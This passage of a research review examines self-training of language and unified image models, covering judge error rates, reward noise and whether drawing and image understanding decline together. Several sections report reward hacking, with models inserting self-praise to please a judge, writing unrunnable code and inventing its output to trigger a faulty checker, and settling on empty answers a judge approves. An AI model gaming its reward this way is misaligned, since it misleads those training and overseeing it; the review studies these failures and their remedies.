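| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true, where answers vary most (entropy) | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% true, chosen by actual CAG | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% true, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
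| All true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Obtaining a random fifth of the labels was no better overall than obtaining none. Choosing which labels to obtain by entropy did not help much either, because a model can be unsure and give varied answers even when the vote is not misleading. Choosing by actual CAG helped the two larger models but not the smallest.

CARE did better than actual CAG even though it could only estimate the gap, so much of its advantage must come from dropping doubtful votes instead of training on them. In support of this, models trained only on the labels bought at random, by entropy or by actual CAG did better than models that also trained on the remaining votes. But reliable votes were still useful, since CARE did worse without them.

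### Adding a rule-based check to a judge

In some tasks, only some cases have a clear right answer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained language models to predict how a computer environment responds to an agent, such as what a terminal prints after a command. A language-model judge scored each prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, for up to 25 points in total.

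The model learned to raise its score without making its predictions more accurate. It inserted self-praise into them, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

To counter this, the researchers wrote programs that check some of the predictions and award either 0 or 25 points. They combined the judge's scores and the program's in a ratio of nine to one. Self-praise cannot influence a program's score, so including it helps keep the reward accurate. But if the ratio applies to each prediction, passing the program's check adds only 2.5 points to the combined score. A wrong prediction would still score higher than a correct one if self-praise raised the judge's score by more than about 2.8 points.

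The anchor alone was therefore probably not enough, and the researchers made two other changes. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the output has only one correct form, and they gave it only the model's prediction, without the reasoning. They describe the three changes together, so it is unclear how much the programs contributed.

They also tried other rewards. Asking a judge whether a prediction was closer to the real output than the original model's prediction led to slow learning. Asking whether the prediction could have come from a real environment hardly worked, partly because the judge often rejected predictions nearly identical to the real output.

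This was not strictly self-judgement, because the researchers do not describe the judge as the model being trained. The same weakness could be worse in a model that judges itself, since training could also make the judge more receptive to praise. The remedy needs far more outside information than buying answers does, including records of real environments and the checking programs.

### Checking images before training

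Han and colleagues recommend having an outside model check the images before a unified model trains on them. The computation required depends on when the check happens. Their procedure generates about 60,000 candidate images, and judging all of them with Qwen2.5-VL-72B would take roughly ten times the computation of using a 7B model. But self-judgement left only about 2,300 examples for ordinary SFT, so checking just those would take about 4% as many checks. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new images, so the outside model would have to keep checking them.

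Even an imperfect checker could help. Suppose a third of the selected images are bad, and the checker removes 70% of those along with 10% of the good ones. The share of bad images then falls to 14%. The checker helps less if it misses the same mistakes as the model, because those are the mistakes most likely to recur throughout the data.

The main objection, which Han and colleagues accept, is that training again depends on a stronger model. That model could also choose or create the data itself, and there may be no stronger model to check the most capable ones.

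This kind of check still needs much less help than ordinary labelling, because the outside model gives only a yes or no on each of a few thousand images. People could do even less by checking only a random sample. With 200 images, they could estimate the share of bad ones to within about seven percentage points. They could then stop a run with very poor data, but they could not remove every bad image.

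### Remedies tested on unified models

Most of these remedies come from research on language models.

| Remedy | Outside information | Tested on unified models |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for moving away | None | Yes, with other safeguards |
| Exploration bonus | None | No |
| Slow copy as teacher | None | No |
| Reworded questions | Rewordings from a larger model | Only a related method |
| Self-checking against rules | Written rules | No |
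| Selective labels | True answers to a fifth of the questions | No |
| Rule-based anchor | Checking programs and real outputs | No, but programs have checked training charts |
| Outside check of images | A verdict on each image | Yes |

*Ask, Solve, Generate* combined a frozen backbone with a penalty for drifting, so its stable results do not show what the penalty would do alone. It also used several wordings of its instructions, but pooled the answers into one vote instead of using the answers from each wording as labels for another.

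The evidence for outside checks is more direct. Janus-Pro-7B gained slightly from having Qwen choose its images, and BAGEL gained more from verified charts drawn by software. Neither experiment tested whether an outside check prevents co-degradation, because the models that judged their own images did not decline. Keeping original data across rounds is another outside safeguard, but most of the evidence for it comes from models that only generate.

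An exploration bonus would be hard to transfer to images because no two are identical, so every one would count as rare. A slowly updated copy of the model would be easier to transfer, since it can score images as well as answer questions. The copy would matter most in reinforcement learning and least in Han and colleagues' basic loop, which finishes judging before training starts. In both cases, it would start with the same blind spots as the model it was judging.

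## How poor the supervision must be to do harm

Outside checks and other safeguards are worth using only if a model's own judgement can be poor enough to cause a decline. The experiment on Janus-Pro-1B doesn't show whether it can, because the researchers made the bad labels themselves. Whether ordinary mistakes would cause a decline depends on how often the judge makes them and whether they follow a pattern the generator can learn.

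### When selection helps

With $p$ again for the share of a model's outputs that are good, and $t$ and $f$ for the shares of good and bad ones that its judge accepts, the share $p'$ of good outputs in the accepted set follows from

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{t}{f}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Selection therefore improves the training set whenever $t$ is greater than $f$, however good or bad the generator is. If 40% of outputs are good, the results are:

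| Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Accepted set that is good | $t - f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 64% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 80% | 90% | 37% | −0.1 |

The judge in the last row is only slightly worse than useless, and one round of selection lowers the share of good outputs by just three percentage points. But if each new model reproduces the accepted outputs exactly and the judge stays the same, that share falls to 17% after ten rounds and 6% after 20.

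A judge that answers at random accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate, so a judge must prefer bad outputs to do harm in this way. That can happen even when nobody has tampered with the labels, as Song, Zhang and colleagues found when two Qwen-1.5 models judged their own mathematics solutions by multiple choice. The corrupted labels were far more extreme, equivalent to a judge that rejects every good picture and accepts only an empty one.

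### Mistakes at random

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same threshold for reinforcement learning. They call the difference between the two acceptance rates $J$, after a statistic known as Youden's index:

$$J = t - f.$$

In their simplest case, a model gives either a good or a bad answer to a prompt, and GRPO changes the probability of a good one at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt_{\text{train}}} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = pt + (1-p)f,$$

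where $t_{\text{train}}$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q$ is the share of answers that earn a reward. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides whether the model improves. With many kinds of good and bad answers, the speed changes but the threshold stays at zero. A penalty for moving away from the original model limits how far the model goes in either direction, but it can't turn a misleading reward into a useful one.

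Rad and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested the effect of incorrect grades by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python programming tasks. They graded each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the grades at random. They trained each version for 1,410 steps and repeated the training five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out tasks at the first attempt.

| $J$ | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Solved after training |
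|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. With $J$ at −0.1, the model lost almost all of its ability. The researchers note that long answers may have added to the damage, because the training software gave no reward to answers it cut off.

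The theory also implies that noise affects only the speed of learning, so every model with a positive $J$ should eventually become equally accurate. The experiment was too short to show this, since the models with noisier grades were still behind when it ended.

False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same $J$. The formula offers an explanation. When only 12.8% of programs are good, the factor $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 for the judge that rejects 70% of good programs and 0.68 for the one that accepts 70% of bad ones, so early learning should be more than twice as fast with false rejections. This fits the result better than the explanation from Rad and colleagues, who relate the difference to how fast errors disappear late in training. That part of their theory predicts an advantage for a judge that never rejects good answers, but that judge did worse.

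Other experiments show that the threshold is only a rough guide. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes experiments in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on some of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the rewards reversed on 30%, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

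### Mistakes that training can exploit

Random flips don't teach a model any particular kind of mistake, since no kind of wrong answer earns more reward than another. But if a checker always accepts the same kind of mistake, the model can earn the reward by making it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built checkers like this for sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which both started with about 20% of answers right and reached about 90% with a perfect checker.

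Two checkers accepted every right answer, but one also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and the other any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker, compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker. The model earned the "Certainly" reward by opening its usual working with that word, but it earned the "python" reward by writing code it could not run and making up the output.

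These checkers never rejected a right answer, so $J$ could not fall below zero, yet one of them destroyed the model's ability. A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, 10% are wrong but contain the trigger word, and 70% are wrong without it. The checker accepts every right answer and every answer with the trigger. The next model learns from the accepted answers, but turns a tenth of the right ones into wrong answers without the trigger. It always reproduces the trigger, because a word is easier to learn than arithmetic.

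| Round | Right answers | Wrong answers that the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 83% |
| 10 | 39% | 93% |
| 20 | 19% | 97% |
| 50 | 1% | 99.9% |

Selection improves the training set in every round, but the model then loses some of its right answers while still making all the kinds of mistakes that the checker accepts. Accuracy rises and then falls, as it does in majority-vote training. The checker's rule stays the same, but its false-acceptance rate rises because the model makes more of these mistakes.

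Egashira and colleagues could partly predict which patterns would do harm. For a pattern $h$, they averaged the true advantage $A^*$ over the set $S_h$ of outputs that contain it:

$$C(h) = \frac{1}{|S_h|}\sum_{x\in S_h} A^*(y,x).$$

A positive $C(h)$ means that outputs with the pattern are better than average. Common patterns with a negative $C(h)$ led to collapse, while common patterns with a positive $C(h)$ usually stopped progress early. Rare patterns with a negative $C(h)$ tended to disappear, because correct answers earned the reward without them.

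The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Another checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy levelled off too low. When the researchers allowed errors only above the right answer, or only below it, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to err in that direction. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse required one at every second step.

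Models also find such patterns without researchers planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Li and colleagues in which five of ten training runs against a language-model judge collapsed on mathematics problems. Within about 170 steps, most of the collapsed runs settled on empty answers, which the judge approved. This makes the empty picture in the Janus-Pro experiment seem more plausible, at least for reinforcement learning, where a model can keep searching for outputs that its judge wrongly accepts.

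A judge that can't tell left from right is less dangerous than one that accepts empty pictures. The first judge accepts both arrangements equally often, and neither is easier to draw, so selection should remove pictures with the wrong objects while leaving the share of reversed pictures about the same. The model would get worse at "left" only if the judge accepted the reversed arrangement more often or the generator learned it more easily.

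### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Some models have improved even when the rewards had nothing to do with the right answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards, according to the conference abstract. Random rewards have a $J$ of zero, so the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts no systematic change. Their model gained only 0.6 points on programming with random rewards.

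Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. They argue that this limit favours what a model already does often, and that some of Qwen's habits happen to help with mathematics. Similar rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

The model may also have already known the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compares random rewards, reversed rewards, and rewards for matching the model's own wrong majority answer. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the results, Qwen2.5 showed signs of having seen benchmark problems before, and only correct rewards produced lasting gains on newly generated arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the change to particular layers of the network, where training switches the model from reasoning to recall.

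Memorisation may not explain all the gains from uninformative rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such gains to a model already being good at the kind of task, which can be true even if it has never seen the test problems. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also argue that uninformative rewards can help on unfamiliar problems. They found that clipping makes a model more certain of its answers, but that this alone is not enough to improve them.

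### Labels that are actually wrong

Shao and colleagues had also reported large gains from training on wrong answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked those answers and found that many were right, including eight in a first sample of 20. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had not recognised the same answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a second language-model check and manual inspection to remove 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

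Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers it had generated itself, which is a better test of self-training than random rewards. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points when a tenth were wrong to 9.8 when all were.

The model trained entirely on its own mistakes still beat the untrained model when each had a single attempt. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so it had probably learned how to present an answer. With several attempts per problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model, so the wrong labels had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

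Labels chosen at random did much more damage. When Zhu and Kang used a random whole number as the answer to each problem, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. This is consistent with the gain that Shao and colleagues found with random rewards, because their model was rewarded equally often for good and bad solutions. When the answer key is a random number, the model gets no reward for nearly every good solution and is rewarded only for matching the wrong number.

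### Thirty-two problems with the wrong majority

He et al. tested whether wrong votes would make training on a small set of problems collapse too. They drew 64 answers to each problem from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and chose 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the total. Each vote during training used only eight samples, so one or two votes were right by chance in a few early steps, but none were after step 100.

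The model became more certain of its wrong answers to these problems, but it did not collapse, and its scores on two other sets of competition problems rose. He and colleagues think training on a small set changes a model only locally, so the model can memorise 32 wrong answers without applying them elsewhere. With 512 or more ordinary problems, the same method collapsed. The number of problems therefore mattered more to stability than the accuracy of the votes.

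The gains probably came from better-presented answers, as Zhu and Kang's comparison with rewards for boxed answers also suggests. Training on the same 32 problems with random rewards would show whether the votes contributed anything.

### How often judges are wrong

Language models that check answers against a known solution usually stay well above the threshold. Gupta and Joshi cite *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai and colleagues, 2025), in which a model checking MATH-500 answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, giving a $J$ of about 0.5.

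Judging an answer is harder without a known solution to compare it with, as when a model judges itself. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, describe "superficial self-reflection", where a model looks over its own answer but does not check it reliably. To address this, they train the model to solve problems and verify its solutions at the same time.

For unified models, the GenEval results of Han and colleagues, which gave a lower limit on false acceptances, also limit $J$. If the judge rejects a share $r$ of all pictures, $J$ is highest when every rejected picture is bad and lowest when every one is good:

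$$-\frac{r}{p} \;\le\; J \;\le\; \frac{r}{1-p}.$$

| Model and category | Pictures that are wrong | Pictures rejected | Possible range of $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B, counting | 38.5% | 2.5% | −0.04 to 0.06 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, position | 25.0% | 5.0% | −0.07 to 0.20 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, colour attributes | 29.0% | 20.0% | −0.28 to 0.69 |
| Show-o, position | 72.0% | 2.0% | −0.07 to 0.03 |
| Show-o, counting | 23.75% | 2.5% | −0.03 to 0.11 |
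| Show-o, colour attributes | 47.0% | 0% | 0 |

On counting and position, both judges were close to the point where a yes/no verdict carries no information. Whether they were slightly above or below it depends on a few pictures per category. If all of Janus-Pro's rejections on counting were right, keeping only the accepted pictures would raise the share of correct pictures from 61.5% to 63.1%.

Such verdicts can't explain why generation often improved by much more than this. Ranking the accepted pictures by the judge's confidence might explain the larger gains, but no error rate has been published for that ranking.

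Self-preference, or rating one's own outputs above equally good outputs from another source, could explain some of this leniency. But in self-training every candidate comes from the same model, so a bonus that raised all the scores equally would not change their order. The bonus would do harm mainly by making the judge answer yes to everything, which reduces $J$ to zero. One could tell self-preference from general leniency by having Show-o judge equally good pictures from another model.

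### How error rates change during training

Rad and colleagues kept the error rates fixed in their experiments and left rates that change to future work. In practice, the rates can change even if the judge does not. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge working without known solutions accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak generator but 83% from a strong one, presumably because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. The same judge wrongly rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If it also accepted 83% of wrong answers to the hardest problems, $J$ on them would be −0.32, and training on its verdicts would make the model worse at the problems it most needs to learn.

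These figures come from comparing different generators, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how often a model in training finds the mistakes that a natural judge accepts. When a model judges itself, the judge's weights change too. A study by He and colleagues tracked this on number puzzles, but it measured only the accuracy of the verdicts, which combines the two error rates. For example, if 80% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is right 80% of the time but has a $J$ of zero.

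For unified models, nobody appears to have published how the two acceptance rates change during self-training. Most of the verdicts Janus-Pro corrected after SFT were false acceptances, which is encouraging, but this finding leaves out the verdicts that got worse and covers only pictures the model drew before training. Its new pictures may contain faults that the judge still misses.

This would not be hard to measure. Researchers could have people label a fixed set of pictures, then have the model judge the same set at several points in training to see how its judgement changes. If people also labelled some of the model's newest pictures at each point, researchers could see whether the generator had learned to draw what the judge wrongly accepts.

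## Whether generation and understanding really rise and fall together

Bad training pictures cause co-degradation only if the damage to a model's image generation also harms its understanding. Janus-Pro-1B lost both abilities when every training picture was worthless, but Janus-Pro-7B's understanding was more stable. Other experiments suggest that the two abilities affect each other, though often in opposite directions.

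### Better drawing, worse judgement on spatial prompts

After SFT on its own verdicts, Janus-Pro-7B got better at drawing prompts such as "a cat on the top of a sofa". Its score on spatial prompts rose from 16.81 to 23.73, and the share of pictures its judge rejected fell from 31% to 22%. But its understanding got worse, even though nobody had corrupted the labels. The win rate was 26.67%, so by Qwen's standard most of the verdicts that changed had been right before training.

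The same happened in every run by Han and colleagues that improved Janus-Pro's spatial drawing:

| Training | Generation score | Own images rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.81 | 31.00% | 50.00% |
| SFT on its own verdicts | 23.73 | 22.00% | 26.67% |
| With the curriculum from the tenth pass | 24.87 | 21.67% | 38.46% |
| With the curriculum from the fourth pass | 23.42 | 23.00% | 26.67% |
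| Also updating the projectors | 21.04 | 23.33% | 35.71% |
| Also updating the projectors and vision encoder | 22.45 | 21.00% | 33.33% |
| SFT on Qwen's choices | 24.14 | 19.33% | 31.25% |
| T2I-R1, outside rewards | 24.22 | 23.67% | 45.00% |

(The projectors are small networks that connect images to the backbone.)

These win rates exclude unchanged verdicts and may rest on very few pictures. The spatial test has 300 prompts, and a win rate of 26.67% could mean as few as four good changes out of 15. In that case, the judge would have lost about 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 12% of the time. If there were eight good changes out of 30, the loss would be 4.7 points and chance would be a much less likely explanation. The seven runs are also not independent, since the model judged the same old pictures each time.

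The best evidence about the cause comes from the run in which Qwen, a much stronger judge, picked the training images. Janus-Pro's spatial judgement still declined, so its own false acceptances were probably not the main problem. Learning to draw spatial arrangements seems to have made it worse at judging them.

The kernel argument allows for this, because a spatial prompt often differs from a competing prompt by a single word. Training the model to draw a cat with a sofa could make the same picture more likely whether the prompt says "on the top of" or "under". Nobody has tested this explanation on Janus-Pro.

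### How often the two abilities moved together

Han and colleagues argue for co-improvement mainly from averages and the number of categories that improved. A stricter test, which their tables also allow, is whether understanding improved in the same categories as generation. For Janus-Pro-7B, the tables cover four ways of training the model on its own verdicts and fifteen prompt categories, or 60 combinations. In 16 of these, the generation score did not change or the win rate was exactly 50%. The other 44 divide as follows.

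| | Win rate above 50% | Win rate below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Generation rose | 21 | 11 |
| Generation fell | 9 | 3 |

Drawing and judgement moved in the same direction in 24 cases and in opposite directions in 20. If they had been unrelated, about 26 cases would have moved in the same direction. Self-training usually improved both, but judgement was no more likely to improve in categories where drawing improved than in those where drawing got worse.

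This check is crude because many of the changes are small enough to be noise, which would hide a real link. It also uses category averages, while the theory concerns particular prompts and pictures. Generation improved most with SFT on T2I-CompBench++, with and without the curriculum, and in ten of those twelve cases generation and understanding both rose. But in the run without the curriculum, the two categories with the highest win rates were those where generation improved least, by less than a point each.

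Han and colleagues report a correlation of 0.53 between gains in generation and gains in unification. This correlation is not evidence that understanding improved along with generation, because unification would also rise if the pictures got better and the judge stayed the same.

The colour results show more clearly that generation can improve while understanding gets worse. Janus-Pro's colour score after SFT was between 73.4 and 73.6 whether the researchers updated only the backbone, the backbone and projectors, or both of these and the vision encoder. The win rates for these three runs were 54.62%, 22.73% and 25.00%. Understanding therefore improved slightly in the first run and got much worse in the other two, although the gains in generation were nearly identical. The effect on understanding must depend on which weights change as well as on how much generation improves.

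### Standard tests of image understanding

General benchmarks give a more favourable picture than the win rates. These are the changes in Janus-Pro-7B's scores, in points, after each kind of self-training:

| Training | Generation | POPE | MMBench | SEED | GQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +8.08 | −0.59 | +0.74 | +0.35 | +0.10 | +2.38 |
| SFT with the curriculum | +8.97 | −0.01 | +0.95 | +0.39 | 0.00 | +2.38 |
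| DPO | +0.23 | +0.02 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.24 | +0.85 |
| DPO with the curriculum | +0.43 | +0.06 | +0.24 | +0.77 | +0.15 | +1.47 |

Of the 20 understanding scores, 17 rose, two fell and one stayed the same. MMMU's usual validation set has 900 questions, so even the largest gain would be only about 21 more correct answers, some of which could be luck. The table is good evidence that self-training did not damage the 7B model's general understanding, and weaker evidence that it helped.

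These results are even weaker evidence that better drawing caused the gains in understanding. Ordinary SFT raised the generation score by 8.08 points and the five understanding scores by an average of 0.60. DPO with the curriculum raised generation by only 0.43 points, but understanding still rose by an average of 0.54. If better drawing had caused the gains, one would expect understanding to differ more between the two runs. Training Janus-Pro on a random selection of its own pictures would show whether the gains depended on better drawing at all.

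### What happens when a model learns both tasks at once

Self-training starts from a model that can already draw and read images, so it is hard to isolate what each ability contributes to the other. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) taught both abilities to a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, that had not learned to use images. The model took in and produced raw pixels, so no pretrained image encoder could mask the effects of training. Some versions learned only to read images, some only to draw them, and some both. The versions that learned both saw as much data for each task as the versions trained on that task alone.

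The researchers compared three designs:

- In the fully shared design, text and all images pass through the language model's weights.
- In the design split by modality, text keeps those weights, while all images go through a new branch that starts from random weights.
- In the design split by task, text and the images being read go through the language model, and only the images being drawn use a new branch.

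In both split designs, the branches can still use each other's information through attention. In the main results below, each "one task" row combines a model that handles only understanding with one that handles only generation, and the last column is a score that predicts how much people would like the pictures.

| Design | Trained on | General questions | Text in images | Detail and space | GenEval2 (drawing) | Predicted preference |
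|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | One task | 67.8 | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 7.05 |
| Fully shared | Both | 68.7 | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 5.92 |
| Split by modality | One task | 64.2 | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 7.72 |
| Split by modality | Both | 61.6 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 7.97 |
| Split by task | Both | 69.0 | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 7.90 |

In the fully shared design, learning both tasks improved understanding but made image generation worse. Most of the loss was in how the pictures looked. Their match to the prompt, which GenEval2 measures, hardly changed, so a judge that checks only that match could miss this kind of decline.

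When the images had their own branch, the effect reversed, and drawing improved while understanding got worse. Accuracy on questions about infographics fell from 52.65% to 44.59%. Both designs used the same mix of data, so the images' route through the network determined which ability got worse.

Wu and colleagues suggest that one task comes to dominate any weights that both tasks share. The language model's weights already encode what words mean, which favours understanding. A new branch has no such bias, and generation dominated it. The training mix may have contributed to this, since it contained more than twice as many examples of generation as of understanding.

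Training on each task still had some benefit for the other. The researchers froze the fully shared models and trained small add-on networks to identify objects, outline regions and estimate depth from the models' internal image features. These networks performed better when the model had also learned to generate images. In the design split by modality, learning to understand images brought the features of generated pictures closer to those of their captions. The two abilities can therefore be linked inside a model even when one of them is getting worse.

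The design split by task avoided both losses. It did better on all three averages than the fully shared model that only read images, and it also did better than the other split design's drawing specialist. But it had extra training in restoring partly hidden images, and the researchers did not train single-task versions of it. Its results therefore show that the two abilities need not conflict, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from the split.

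### Gains from shared knowledge

Generation and understanding improved each other most clearly when both tasks required the same knowledge. Wu and colleagues used the design split by task to train one model both to write the code for an icon and to draw an icon from its code. The model scored 81.70 at writing code and 86.52 at drawing, compared with 80.64 and 80.21 for specialist models. In a similar experiment on three-dimensional space, the average over nine understanding tests rose from 57.15 to 59.01, and the model also drew scenes from new viewpoints more accurately.

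Some of this benefit may come from training on more examples, whatever the task. The researchers tested this for geometry. Adding practice at drawing and editing diagrams raised accuracy on one set of problems, Geometry3K, from 59.90% to 65.39%. Using the same diagrams for written description exercises instead raised it to 63.56%, about two thirds of the gain. On a second set, description did slightly better than drawing. Drawing had a clearer advantage on MathVerse, a broader test of mathematics with diagrams, where it scored 63.15% against 59.11% for description. The experiments on icons and three-dimensional space did not include this comparison.

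### Unified models and models that only read

The evidence from finished models is less encouraging. *UniG2U-Bench* tested unified models, and comparable models that can read images but not generate them, on 3,000 questions about everything from charts to mazes and visual illusions. Of the 17 unified models that answered directly, 13 scored lower than their comparison model and the other four scored higher.

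The researchers describe the comparison models as the ones that the unified models were developed from, but many are substitutes. BAGEL, for example, scored 2.5 points above LLaVA-OneVision but was not developed from it. Five unified models started from a vision-language model of the same family as their comparison model, and all five scored lower than that comparison model, by 1.5 to 7.8 points. One of the five, JavisGPT, has the same score in every category as an unrelated model, TokenFlow-XL, which suggests a copying error.

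Overall scores also hide large differences between tasks. Janus-Pro scored 1.5 points higher overall than its substitute, but this combines a gain of 16.5 points on practical tasks with a fall from 74% to 29% on charts.

The researchers blame interference between the two training goals. They reject forgetting because unified models also train on a lot of understanding data. But forgetting could still be a cause, since that data may be poorer than what the original model learned from. Wu and colleagues' matched models are better evidence about causes. In their fully shared design, learning to generate images did not lower average understanding.

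Spatial tasks and visual illusions were exceptions to the general decline. On five selected subtasks of these kinds, Show-o2 averaged 22.4% and BAGEL 20.6%, compared with 17.4% for LLaVA-OneVision. Along with the experiment on three-dimensional space, this suggests that learning to draw does not inevitably damage spatial understanding. Janus-Pro's spatial judgement declined after it was trained only to draw pictures, with no questions to answer.

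The benchmark also showed that poor drawing can harm understanding without any change in the weights. The researchers asked some models to draw a helpful picture before answering. Of the seven with overall results for both methods, six did worse when they drew first, including Ovis-U1, which fell from 32.15% to 24.19%. Wrong drawings misled the models when they answered. BAGEL was the exception, largely because drawing each step helped it keep track of its progress in puzzles. Its accuracy on mazes rose from 2.1% to 28.1%. If self-training damaged the drawing of a model that draws before answering, its answers could get worse even if it read images as well as before.

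### What carries over to self-training

The models in both studies learned generation and understanding from outside data, so neither study can show how far the harm from a model's own bad labels spreads. But they show that sharing weights doesn't determine whether one task helps or hurts the other, and that understanding can decline without any false acceptances.

Janus-Pro most resembles the fully shared design, because its separate encoders feed a single backbone. Understanding held up in that design, but the model was also trained on understanding tasks throughout. Han and colleagues' self-training includes no equivalent training. *UniCorn* provides some evidence that such training matters, because BAGEL lost most of its understanding in the variant trained only on its best pictures.

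BAGEL's loss of understanding also shows that separate pathways are not enough to protect it. In the design split by task, the prompt passes through the branch that reads images, so training on drawing can still change that branch. The same may have happened in BAGEL. Freezing the weights used for reading images, as *Ask, Solve, Generate* does, protects understanding more reliably.

### When a joint decline is most likely

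Training that harms generation can also harm understanding only if it changes weights that understanding uses. Whether understanding declines also depends on the prompts. By the kernel argument, both abilities are most likely to decline together when the rival prompts are clearly different from the training prompt, or when every prompt has the same worthless picture. A judge that approves blank pictures for all kinds of prompt is therefore more likely to harm both abilities than one that confuses two directions.

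The type of reward matters too, at least in language models. *Co-rewarding* tested models on other subjects after their training on mathematics had collapsed. Models trained with confidence rewards had also become worse at programming and general knowledge, while those trained with majority voting performed about the same as before on other tasks. This may be because confidence rewards encourage repetition and very short answers, which would spoil an answer on any subject. Majority voting can lead a model to end every mathematics problem with "1", but that need not affect how it writes a program. The experiment involved only text, so it is an analogy for what might happen between drawing and reading.

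The evidence that small models are more at risk is weaker, because it comes mainly from comparing two sizes of Janus-Pro on one artificial set of labels. Design can also matter, since understanding rose in one of Wu and colleagues' designs and fell in another, even though all their models started from the same language model. Show-o has only about 1.3 billion weights, close to the smaller Janus-Pro, but its average scores for both generation and understanding rose after SFT on its own verdicts. Its judge changed few of those verdicts, so the gain in understanding is uncertain, but there was no sign of the joint decline that the corrupted labels caused in Janus-Pro-1B.
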